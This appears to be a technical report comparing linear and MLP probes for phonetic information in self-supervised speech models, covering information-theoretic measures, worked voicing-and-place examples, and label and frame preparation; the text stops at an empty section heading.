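# Linear and nonlinear probes for phonetic information in neural speech models

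## Phones, speech-model layers and the two kinds of probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, without changing the network, to find out what those activations encode. In speech research, the network is usually a large model trained on unlabelled recordings. The probe usually takes the model's activations for a fiftieth of a second of audio and predicts which speech sound the speaker was making. If it predicts well on recordings outside its training set, the activations must carry information about speech sounds. What else researchers can conclude depends largely on the classifier. Most studies use linear probes or small neural networks with a hidden layer, and the two sometimes give different results.

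### Phones, phonemes and features

A phone is a speech sound as someone produces it, while a phoneme is a category of sounds that a language uses to tell words apart. Phoneticians write phones in square brackets and phonemes between slashes. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the English words *peak*, *speak* and *beak*. The *p* of *peak* is the aspirated phone [pʰ], which comes with a puff of air, while the *p* of *speak* has no puff and is a plain [p]. No two English words differ only in that puff, so both phones belong to one phoneme, /p/. *Peak* and *beak* are different words, so /b/ is a separate phoneme. But the sound at the start of *beak* can also be a plain [p], so the same phone can count as /p/ in *speak* and as /b/ in *beak*, depending on its position in the word.

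A probe can therefore sort the same three words in two ways: by phone, which separates *peak* from *speak* and *beak*, or by phoneme, which groups *peak* and *speak* together and separates them from *beak*. Martin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of label. Many other papers write "phoneme classification" whichever kind they use. Below, "phone" is the general word for what a probe predicts, and "phoneme" appears where the distinction matters or where a study uses it for its own labels.

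Phoneticians also break sounds down into features. Voicing is whether the vocal folds vibrate, place is where the speaker narrows or closes the mouth, and manner is how the air gets through. Going from *peak* to *beak* changes the voicing of the first consonant. Going from *peak* to *teak* moves its place from the lips to the ridge behind the upper teeth, and going from *beak* to *meek* changes its manner from a plosive (a full closure, then a release) to a nasal.

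Voicing in plosives depends partly on voice onset time, the delay between the release of the consonant and the start of vocal-fold vibration. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) describes a 1967 experiment by Lisker and Abramson in which listeners heard /b/ when the delay was below 25 milliseconds and /p/ when it was above, with no range in between where both seemed equally likely.

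### From a waveform to one vector per frame

Speech reaches a model as a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 first pass this list through seven convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the signal. The filters advance five positions at a time in the first layer and two in each of the other six, so the sequence shrinks by a factor of 5 × 2⁶ = 320. This leaves one vector for every 320 readings, a 20-millisecond stretch called a frame. In wav2vec 2.0, each of these vectors draws on 400 readings, or 25 milliseconds, about as long as the delay in voicing that distinguishes *peak* from *beak*.

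A stack of Transformer layers comes next. Each layer computes a new vector for every frame by mixing in information from the other frames. The smaller ("Base") versions of both models have 12 layers, so one second of speech, about 49 frames, yields about 590 vectors to probe, each containing 768 numbers. In this report, h denotes one of these vectors, the activation at one layer for one frame.

Because of the mixing, h describes a frame in its context. A probe that seems to recognise the /p/ of *speak* may instead be detecting the [s] just before it. Martin and colleagues guarded against this by adding a third class of other sounds that follow [s], so detecting the [s] was no longer enough.

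Three model families recur in this literature, and none of them uses phone labels in training.

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced contrastive predictive coding (CPC) in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Convolutions produce a vector for every 10 milliseconds of audio, and a recurrent network reads these vectors in order, keeping a running summary of 256 numbers. The model is trained to use that summary to pick out the true vectors of the next 12 steps from among wrong ones.

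*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) kept the contrastive idea but trained the model to fill in gaps instead of predicting what comes next. Training masks about half of the time steps. For each masked step, the model has to pick out the correct vector, rounded to entries from a learned codebook, from among 100 distractors from the same utterance.

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) also masks stretches of speech, but its task is plain classification, predicting the cluster number of each masked frame. For the first round of training, the clusters come from applying k-means (an algorithm that groups nearby vectors) to MFCCs, a compact hand-designed description of the sound spectrum. For the second round, k-means is applied to the outputs of the first-round model's sixth Transformer layer. The clusters correlate with phones but are not identical to them.

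### The two probes

The linear probe is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per phone and b holds one constant per phone. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, which is that phone's score once the constant is added. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that p is a list of probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels probable. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this is a convex problem: no poor local minimum exists for the training to get stuck in.

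The other common probe is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. With one hidden layer it is

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This step makes the probe nonlinear. Without it, the formula would reduce to softmax(W₂W₁h + W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a linear probe with weight matrix W₂W₁.

*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses an MLP probe with 256 hidden units, and a linear probe as a check, to classify 38 phones from a 768-dimensional layer. The sizes of both probes can be calculated from these numbers.

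| Probe | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 38 × 768 weights + 38 constants | 29,222 |
| MLP, hidden layer | 256 × 768 weights + 256 constants | 196,864 |
| MLP, output layer | 38 × 256 weights + 38 constants | 9,766 |
| MLP, both layers | | 206,630 |

The MLP has about seven times as many parameters as the linear probe, but it is nonlinear because its boundaries between phones can bend, not because it is larger. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, fit linear probes for 57 phones to the language model Gemma-4-12B, whose vectors have 3,840 coordinates. Each of those probes has 218,937 parameters, more than the MLP in the table, but its boundaries cannot bend.

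### What "linearly separable" means

If a layer had only two coordinates, each frame could be plotted as a point on a two-dimensional graph. The phones [pʰ] and [b] would be linearly separable if a straight line could put all the [pʰ] frames on one side and all the [b] frames on the other. A linear probe for two phones classifies each frame by which side of such a line it falls on. With three coordinates the boundary is a flat plane, and with 768 it is a hyperplane, the equivalent flat boundary in a higher-dimensional space. A probe for 38 phones has a hyperplane for every pair of phones, made up of the points where their two scores are equal.

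In a different hypothetical arrangement, the horizontal coordinate is 0 for low-pitched voices and 1 for high-pitched ones. The vertical coordinate is a cue to the consonant that is 0 for [pʰ] and 1 for [b] in low-pitched voices, and the reverse in high-pitched ones. The red [pʰ] dots are then at the corners (0,0) and (1,1) of a square, and the blue [b] dots are at (0,1) and (1,0). No straight line separates the two colors. The best line classifies three of the four corners correctly, which gives an accuracy of 75% if each corner has the same number of dots.

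The two coordinates together still determine the phone every time, and an MLP probe needs only two hidden units to use them. If the coordinates are x and y, the hidden units can compute u = ReLU(x + y) and v = ReLU(x + y − 1). A straight line can separate the colors when the dots are plotted by u and v, because u − 2v is 0 at both red corners and 1 at both blue ones. The example is invented, but it illustrates what matters in practice, which is that a layer can contain all the information about the phone even when a linear probe cannot fully read it.

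Phones overlap in real speech, so hardly any layer separates them without error, and researchers use "linearly separable" loosely for layers where few errors remain. In a space of 768 dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always split up to about 1,500 points into two groups, even when the grouping is random, and 1,500 frames is only half a minute of speech. Perfect separation of a small training set is therefore not evidence that a layer encodes phones, and researchers need to measure a probe's accuracy on held-out recordings.

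### Early probes of speech models

Alain and Bengio took the word "probe" from measurement and compared their linear classifiers to thermometers that take readings at many places in a network at once without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Linear probes were a natural choice for image classifiers because these networks end in a linear layer that predicts the same classes as the probes, so training pushes the network to make those classes linearly separable. This justification doesn't apply to a phone probe on HuBERT, because no part of HuBERT's training task classifies phones.

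Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, describe a 2015 study in which Nagamine and colleagues tracked how the units of a phoneme recogniser responded to different sounds, without using a classifier. The study found units selective for voicing, place and manner.

Later work followed the approach of two 2017 studies, one using a linear probe and the other a nonlinear one. Alishahi and colleagues examined a recurrent network that had learned to match spoken captions with images. They averaged its activations over each phoneme and trained a linear probe on the averages, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Phonemes were easiest to recover from the first two of the five recurrent layers, but even the last layer retained substantial information about them.

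Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used an MLP with 500 hidden units to predict phones from the layers of DeepSpeech2, a recogniser trained to turn audio into letters. The labels were 60 phones from TIMIT, a corpus of English sentences with hand-marked phone boundaries. Of the seven recurrent layers, the fifth did best, with 33.67% of frames correct, compared with 7.25% for always guessing the most common phone. They report in a footnote that a linear classifier scored lower overall but showed similar trends across layers. If that held everywhere, the choice of probe would matter little for comparing layers, because the MLP would raise accuracy at every layer without changing the trend. Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*,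 extended the work to written characters and articulatory features. As Chrupała and colleagues observe, none of these studies reported how well phonemes could be predicted from an untrained copy of the network.

Van den Oord and colleagues classified frames into 41 phone classes from CPC features, with 64.6% accuracy using a linear probe and 72.5% after adding one hidden layer. They concluded that "not all the information encoded is linearly accessible". The same architecture trained directly on phone labels reached 74.6%, so CPC falls ten points short of supervised training with the linear probe but only about two with the hidden layer.

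### A practice still divided

Nine years after those first studies, researchers have not settled on one probe. Rahul and colleagues use only linear probes. Two other papers do the same: *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), which probes for phonemes in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and *Lost but not erased* (2026), which studies the traces that a first language leaves in a model later trained on another. *InsideSSL* (2026) justifies this restriction on the grounds that a linear mapping measures the "immediate accessibility" of information in a layer. Tanibata and colleagues mainly use an MLP probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, cites both advocates of simple probes and an argument that only the most complex probe gives the best estimate of what a model contains. The review treats a probing score as depending on the probe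 and its training data as well as on the model.

The choice between a linear and an MLP probe can decide which model scores higher. *S-JEPA* (Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model of the same name and compares it with HuBERT and with WavLM, a relative of HuBERT trained with noise added to the audio. S-JEPA learns to predict a probability distribution over clusters, whereas HuBERT learns to predict a single cluster. Both probes predicted phonemes from each model's final layer, and the MLP had two hidden layers of 256 units.

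| Model | Linear probe, % correct | MLP probe, % correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 86.1 | 87.5 | 1.4 |
| HuBERT | 84.8 | 86.5 | 1.7 |
| S-JEPA | 82.8 | 88.0 | 5.2 |

Of the three models, S-JEPA scores lowest with the linear probe and highest with the MLP probe. Its half-point lead over WavLM with the MLP is small, but scores varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points across three random splits of the data, and its 3.3-point deficit with the linear probe is far outside that range. Ioannides and colleagues suggest that S-JEPA encodes phonetic information in a form that nonlinear methods can recover more easily. Someone choosing among the three models for their phonetic content still has two rankings from the same activations, and it is unclear which one better describes the models.

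## Deciding whether to measure information present or information easily read

The ranking of S-JEPA, HuBERT and WavLM changes with the probe because the two probes measure different things. A researcher may want to know how much information about phones an activation contains in any form, or how much of it a simple classifier can read. Information theory defines both quantities, and the researcher should decide which one to measure before choosing a probe.

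### Mutual information and its estimate

Entropy measures uncertainty about a label Y, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of frames with label y. For 38 equally common phones, the entropy is log₂ 38, or 5.25 bits. In real speech it is lower, because some phones are much more common than others. Seeing the activation h usually removes some of the uncertainty. What remains is H(Y | h), which comes from the same formula with p(y | h) in place of p(y), averaged over activations. Mutual information is the reduction:

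I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

Counting labels gives a good estimate of H(Y). H(Y | h) is harder, because nobody knows the true probabilities p(y | h). A trained probe supplies a substitute, its own probabilities q(y | h). The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y | h) over frames, where y is the correct label of each frame. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this quantity into two parts:

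−log₂ q(y | h) = −log₂ p(y | h) + log₂ [p(y | h) / q(y | h)]

The first part averages to H(Y | h). The second averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative and is zero only for a perfect probe. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Y | h), which means that

H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ I(Y; h)

If the phone labels have 5 bits of entropy and a linear probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits, the activation contains at least 4.1 bits of information about the phone. If an MLP probe reaches 0.7 bits, the activation contains at least 4.3 bits, and the linear probe gave a looser bound on the same quantity. The cross-entropies have to come from held-out frames, because a probe that has memorised its training frames can reach a cross-entropy below H(Y | h) on them. Most software reports cross-entropy in natural-log units, and dividing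 by 0.693 converts these to bits.

If every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, the highest bound is the most informative. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-scoring probe they can find, however complex. They argue that, in terms of mutual information, a probe learning the task is no different from a probe revealing what the model encodes, a distinction that had made others wary of complex probes. Accordingly, they trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data.

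Their results also show how far such a bound can fall short. They probed BERT, a language model, for parts of speech, and compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For Turkish, the best MLP on BERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits, against 0.23 for fastText. A BERT vector almost certainly identifies its word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so BERT's vectors can't contain less information about part of speech. The MLPs on BERT must therefore have missed at least about 0.13 bits, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to limited training data. Estimates for two speech models could also fall short by different amounts, so a higher estimate for one doesn't prove that it contains more phonetic information.

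Accuracy is an even rougher guide. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) derives the range of information estimates that a given accuracy allows. A probe for 38 phones that is right on 85% of frames has a cross-entropy of at least 0.15 bits, because it gives the correct phone a probability below one half on each frame it gets wrong, so its loss there is at least 1 bit. But its cross-entropy would exceed 4 bits at the same accuracy if it gave the correct phone a probability only just above 1/38 on the frames it gets right. Real probes are rarely that unsure, and Choi and colleagues find accuracy a reasonable proxy, but reporting an amount of information still requires the cross-entropy.

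### The data processing inequality and single frames

Mutual information has an awkward property for anyone who compares layers. If some process computes h′ from h and has no other access to the recording, then h′ can't contain more information about the label than h did. This is the data processing inequality. Each layer of a speech model works only from the layer below, and the first works from the waveform X, so

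I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; layer 1) ≥ I(Y; layer 2) ≥ …

Measured by the information present, no layer of HuBERT is more informative about phones than the raw waveform. Alain and Bengio illustrate the problem with a photograph of a lion next to the same image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

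For text, Pimentel and colleagues show that if BERT never produces the same vectors for two different sentences, the vectors determine the sentence and so contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. They call the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" under their own definition, and suggest that future work should define how easy information is to extract. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agree that choosing probes purely for performance reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the representation. Choosing the simplest linear probes worked no better in their experiments, where a code that only identifies each word seemed to encode more grammar than BERT.

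The inequality applies to whole layers, meaning the vectors of all frames together. Phone probes usually read one frame's vector, which attention computes from every frame in the layer below. For example, a frame in the silent closure of the [t] in *seat* sounds, on its own, much like one in the closure of the [p] in *seep*, but the vowel just before the closure ends differently in the two words. When attention adds that cue to the silent frame's vector, the vector gains information about the phone. The layer as a whole gains none, because the vowel's frames already contained that information.

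Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, observed this kind of movement in text. They trained a Transformer to fill in masked words and estimated the mutual information between each word and its own vector at each layer. For the estimate, they sorted the vectors of 5 million word occurrences into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster numbers in place of the vectors. The information fell through most of the network and recovered in the top two layers. They point out that a layer as a whole can't regain information lost in earlier layers, so the recovered information must have come from the vectors of other words. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 also learn by filling in masked stretches, so a rise in phone information at single frames wouldn't be surprising in those models.

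The inequality also doesn't apply to averages, and many studies average the vectors over all frames of a phone before probing. An average over frames can't distinguish a sound that gets louder from one that gets quieter. But a later layer can compare neighbouring frames and mark each one as "getting louder", and the average will preserve that mark. The later average then contains information that the earlier one had lost, even when the model receives no audio from outside the phone. Choi and colleagues argue that when a linear probe's estimate rises with depth, the true mutual information can only have stayed the same or fallen, and the label has become easier to read. That follows for whole layers, but their experiments probe averages, which weakens the argument.

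### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on who is reading. The definition starts from a family V of probes, such as all linear ones, each of which turns an activation into probabilities for the labels. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe f in the family can reach:

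H_V(Y | h) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | h)

H_V(Y) is the same minimum for probes in V that ignore h, and the usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Every family V must include probes that ignore the activation, so that usable information is never negative. Linear probes meet this condition because the probabilities depend only on the constants b when W is zero. H_V(Y) is then the ordinary entropy H(Y). Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, and is equal or lower for linear or MLP probes.

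Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, since unlimited computation would break the code. A reader without the key can learn the topic only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information for that reader. Similarly, a speech model's layers can turn a waveform from which a linear probe reads almost nothing into vectors from which it reads most phones.

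In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. A unique number assigned to each sentence would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, even though the vectors are more useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, and show that ordinary probing estimates usable information when the score is cross-entropy.

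The estimate is again H(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy. For a linear probe, it is both a loose lower bound on mutual information and a direct estimate of linearly usable information. Speech researchers have mostly treated it as a measure of mutual information. *Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective* (Liu, Yeh and Glass, 2024) estimates mutual information with linear probes, and *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) applies the method to phonemes in noisy recordings. If such an estimate falls as the noise grows, the noise may have destroyed phonetic information or only made it harder for a linear probe to read. Treating the estimate as linearly usable information avoids this ambiguity, because that quantity falls in either case.

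Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for simple enough families, the likely error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data roughly halves it. The proof assumes independent examples, but consecutive frames within a vowel are nearly identical, so a speech corpus contains far fewer independent examples than frames.

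The definition assumes that the probe has unlimited training data, which is unrealistic for a language with an hour of labelled speech. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead measures how much information a learner could extract after a given number of labelled examples. With very few examples, learners overfit BERT's long vectors and did worse than with a plain categorical code. As the data grow, the measure approaches mutual information if the probe family contains the true probabilities, and usable information if it does not.

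### A worked example with voicing and place

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is +1 for voiced plosives and −1 for voiceless ones. The second, x₂, is +1 for sounds made at the lips and −1 for sounds made at the ridge behind the teeth. The four combinations, [b], [d], [p] and [t], are equally common. The label is the product x₁x₂, so it is +1 for [b] and [t] and −1 for [d] and [p]. Phoneticians don't normally group plosives this way, but the arithmetic is simple.

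The two coordinates determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe gives the label +1 a score of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, which a logistic function turns into a probability. With all three parameters at zero, the probability is one half for every frame, and the cross-entropy is 1 bit. Training would move w₁ only if x₁ were correlated with the label, and it isn't, because half of the voiced sounds and half of the voiceless ones have the label +1. The same is true of x₂. Since the training problem is convex, a point that no small change improves is the best point overall. The linear probe therefore stays at zero, has 50% accuracy, and extracts 0 bits of usable information.

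The four points form a square like the earlier one, so a line can still classify three of them correctly. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 does this, but it gives the wrong class a high probability for [t], and its cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, worse than guessing. Accuracy is unstable here. If the training set contains slightly too few [t] frames, the weights change a little and accuracy on balanced test data jumps to 75%. With slightly too many, it drops to 25%. The cross-entropy stays close to 1 bit in both cases.

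As with the earlier square, an MLP with two hidden units can score 100%. If the model's next layer keeps both coordinates and adds x₁x₂ as a third, a linear probe can also score 100% by putting all its weight on the new coordinate.

| Coordinates | Mutual information | Linearly usable information | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |
| x₁, x₂, x₁x₂ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |

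The second layer contains no information that the first lacked. Its contribution was a multiplication, and only the linear probe registers it.

### Fine-tuning as a larger probe

Choi and colleagues keep mutual information as the goal and treat a linear probe as one of many ways to estimate it. They compare it with fine-tuning, which continues training the model's later layers together with a new classifier. For layer 6 of a 12-layer model, the six layers above it and the classifier form one large probe. The linear probe and this large probe both learn by minimising cross-entropy, so both give lower bounds on the information that layer 6 contains about the label. Choi and colleagues call linear probing and fine-tuning equivalent in this sense. However, the larger probe can come closer to the true value, and its estimates were always higher in their tests on a speech model.

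Choi and colleagues contrast this with the approach of Xu and colleagues, which builds the limits of the probe into the definition of information. Both approaches calculate the same number from a linear probe, but they describe the shortfall differently. For Choi and colleagues, both rows of the table contain 1 bit, which the probe estimates well in the second row and badly in the first. For Xu and colleagues, both estimates are correct and the rows differ in usable information. The first description would hide this difference, which the second layer produced.

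Fine-tuning passes the vectors of all frames through the later layers, whereas a linear probe reads a single frame or an average. Part of the difference between their scores can therefore come from information lost in averaging rather than from a nonlinear code.

### The case for linear probes, and its limits

A positive result from a linear probe implies more than one from a nonlinear probe. If a linear probe reads 4 bits, the activation contains at least 4 bits, and a large enough MLP can read them too. But if the activation contains 4 bits, a linear probe may not be able to read them, even when an MLP can. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly states that expressive probes may better estimate whether information is present, while linear probes test the more specific question of whether it is linearly decodable. Linear functions are only one family among many,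 so it remains open whether linear decodability deserves special attention.

One argument for linear probes is that their weights define directions. The difference between a linear probe's scores for [p] and [b] is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so a step of a given size along the direction of those weights changes the odds of [p] against [b] by the same factor wherever it starts. In an MLP probe, the effect of a step depends on which hidden units are active at that point. But a direction that separates [p] from [b] may not be the only one that does. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), which examines how text models choose between *a* and *an*, notes that linearly readable information may be spread over several dimensions.

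The direction also doesn't have to be prominent in the model. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, although they accounted for only about 20% of the variance in its output. They accounted for 99% in a 1,024-unit network trained on the task with a strong penalty on large weights. Untrained networks may not reveal phones as well, because recovering two smooth numbers is much easier than recovering phones from a waveform. Still, a good linear score alone can't show that training organised the model around phones.

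A stronger argument for linear probes is that they can compute little themselves. A linear probe can't multiply voicing by place, so if it reads the product, something before the probe must have computed it. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how a nonlinear probe can differ, using networks that model atoms and molecules. The study removed from the activations everything that a linear function of chemical composition could predict, then probed for average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Linear regression explained none of the variation, but boosted decision trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained 68% to 95% of it by rebuilding the mass from traces that the linear removal had missed. The paper calls this inflation, though it would be the right result for someone measuring mutual information, because the traces were present in the activations.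 Linear probes can also memorise labels in high dimensions, and researchers check for this with control tasks, which use randomly assigned labels.

Linear probes aren't the only probes that limit computation, however. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, note that two models can give identical outputs while their final activations differ by an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift). They argue that a probe family should therefore be unaffected by such a change of coordinates. If the family also has a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients that enter its scores linearly, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of coordinates, which would solve the voicing-and-place example without a hidden layer. On a grammatical agreement task in the Pythia language models, a restricted degree-2 probe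 beat the linear one by 17 to 20 points of AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate two classes. So these models contain some information in a form that linear probes read poorly. For 768 coordinates, though, a full degree-2 probe needs 296,065 coefficients per phone, while a linear probe needs 769. The theorem doesn't cover MLPs, because their scores aren't linear in their weights, but the MLP family is also unaffected by the change of coordinates, since the first layer can absorb any affine map.

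A more practical reason to prefer linear probes is that their training is convex, so a low score reflects the activations and the amount of data, whereas a low MLP score may also reflect a poor training run. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) trained both kinds of probe to detect nonverbal aspects of speech at 19 layers of four audio-language models. The MLP scored 1.0 point lower than the linear probe on average and 4.1 points lower at one layer. An MLP with 256 hidden units can reproduce any linear probe for up to 128 labels, so the deficit must come from how the MLP was fitted. The paper presents the result as a sign that the linear scores are close to the ceiling for both kinds of probe. That may be true, but an MLP that scores below what MLPs can achieve is weak evidence about a ceiling. Convexity guarantees the lowest training loss but not good performance on new speakers, and it is not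 unique to linear probes, since training a full degree-2 probe is also convex.

The last argument is that linearly readable information is available to the next Transformer layer in its first step, because attention heads begin by multiplying their input vectors by matrices. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose a more general rule that a probe should have the same structure as a component if it is meant to measure how much that component could extract. They built a probe shaped like an attention head and trained it to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence from BERT. It extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits, while a version with tighter constraints extracted only 23. None of BERT's actual attention heads produced weights that closely resembled grammatical trees, so the probe's result shows only what an attention head could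 extract.

The same rule also gives the best argument against relying on linear probes alone. After attention, each Transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which is an MLP with one hidden layer. A single block could compute the product of voicing and place and use it straight away. Under the rule, an MLP probe is the right choice for that block, and a linear probe underestimates what the model could use. As Belinkov notes in his review, advocates of simple probes warn that complex ones may find features the network never uses, but linear probes may also find such features.

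### Matching the probe to the question

Someone who wants to know whether a layer still distinguishes [pʰ] from [p] should use the strongest probe that the data allow. A good score shows that the layer does, but a poor score is inconclusive because the estimate is a lower bound and a better probe might still succeed. Someone who plans to attach a linear classifier to a speech model should measure linearly usable information, since the classifier can't use information in any other form. The linear measure also suits a study of what each layer does to the signal, because mutual information computed over whole layers can't increase from one layer to the next, even when a layer makes the information easier to read.

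The linear scores show that phonemes are easier to read linearly from WavLM's final layer than from S-JEPA's. S-JEPA's half-point lead in the MLP scores doesn't prove that it contains more phonetic information, because the scores come from an MLP of one particular size and a different probe could reverse the lead. But the MLP surpassed WavLM's linear score using the same S-JEPA vectors as the linear probe, so S-JEPA's low linear score can't be explained by its final layer lacking the information needed to match WavLM's linear score.

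## Preparing labels, frames and baselines

Before training either probe, a researcher must turn recordings into examples, each pairing an activation with a phone label. Several steps in this preparation can change a score by much more than the half-point lead S-JEPA had over WavLM.

### Hand-marked and automatic labels

TIMIT has 630 speakers, hand-marked boundaries and 61 phone labels. Tanibata and colleagues follow the usual practice of merging these labels into 39 classes, then drop silence, leaving 38. The standard merger combines similar sounds, such as [ʃ] and [ʒ], and moves the silent closures of plosives into the silence class. A study that drops silence therefore never tests its probe on the closure of a [t], where the sound in the frame itself contains the least information about the phone.

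Most other corpora have no hand-marked boundaries, so researchers use forced alignment. The software takes a recording and its transcript, looks up each word in a pronunciation dictionary, and finds the most probable position for each phone. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) compared the most widely used aligner's boundaries with hand-corrected ones. The aligner's mean error was 12.1 milliseconds on TIMIT and 13.9 on Buckeye, a corpus of spontaneous speech. In both corpora, about one boundary in six was off by more than 25 milliseconds, which is longer than a frame. A newer neural aligner had a mean error of 43.6 milliseconds on TIMIT.

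These errors mislabel a sizeable share of the audio because phones are short. TIMIT has 216,284 phones in 5.38 hours, or one boundary about every 90 milliseconds. If each boundary is off by 12 milliseconds on average, roughly 13% of the audio gets the label of a neighbouring phone. A probe that recovered the hand-marked phones perfectly would then score only about 87% against the automatic labels. A probe could score higher by learning the aligner's systematic errors, such as starting plosives too early, but the improvement wouldn't reflect phonetic knowledge.

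Forced alignment also takes its labels from the pronunciations in a dictionary, which may not match what the speaker said. A dictionary that gives *peak* and *speak* the same P yields phoneme labels, even if a study calls them phones. The current version of the Montreal aligner offers a narrower phone set that distinguishes some variants of the same phoneme, but an error in the transcript or dictionary still produces wrong labels.

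Some frames span two phones. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* gives an average phone length of about 65 milliseconds, so about three in ten 20-millisecond frames contain a boundary. *Lost but not erased* labels such a frame with the phone that fills most of it. If the frame contains only one boundary, this is also the phone at its midpoint. Leaving these frames out usually raises the score, but the probe is then never tested on transitions. The alignment between labels and activations is also worth checking, because a shift of one frame mislabels about three frames in ten.

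### Frames, averages and clips

A probe can classify every frame separately, only the centre frame of each phone, or an average over the phone's frames. With separate frames, a 200-millisecond vowel supplies ten examples and a 40-millisecond consonant supplies two, so longer phones dominate both training and the score. With centre frames or averages, each phone counts once. Per-frame and per-phone accuracies therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model and recordings.

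An average over all frames that touch a phone also includes parts of its neighbours. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) averages only the central third of each phone to reduce the effects of coarticulation. For a typical phone, that is about 22 milliseconds, or roughly the centre frame. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) compared centre frames with full averages by testing whether vector sums such as [b] − [d] + [t] are close to [p]. Centre frames did as well as averages and often better. This suggests that averaging isn't necessary, though the evidence is only indirect for probes because the test uses no trained classifier.

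The audio given to the model also matters. A researcher can pass in the whole recording and then select each phone's frames, or cut out the phone first and pass in only that clip. HuBERT's convolutions turn a 65-millisecond clip of 1,040 samples into three vectors, so the Transformer layers can combine information from only those three.

In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) measured the effect of such cuts. They trained linear phone probes on HuBERT's activations for whole utterances, then gave HuBERT only a window of audio around each frame. Very narrow windows raised the error considerably, but with a two-second window it was close to its original value at every layer. In another test on layer 9, removing everything more than 400 milliseconds after the frame raised the error from 11.9% to 12.5%. They didn't retrain the probes, so the errors for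 narrow windows reflect both HuBERT having less context and the probes receiving unfamiliar vectors.

Cutting the audio into individual sounds before running the model is reasonable for studying how a model represents a sound on its own, although these models never trained on such short clips. For most other questions, the whole utterance is the better input. The random masking used in training should be off in either case.

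### Keeping training and test data apart

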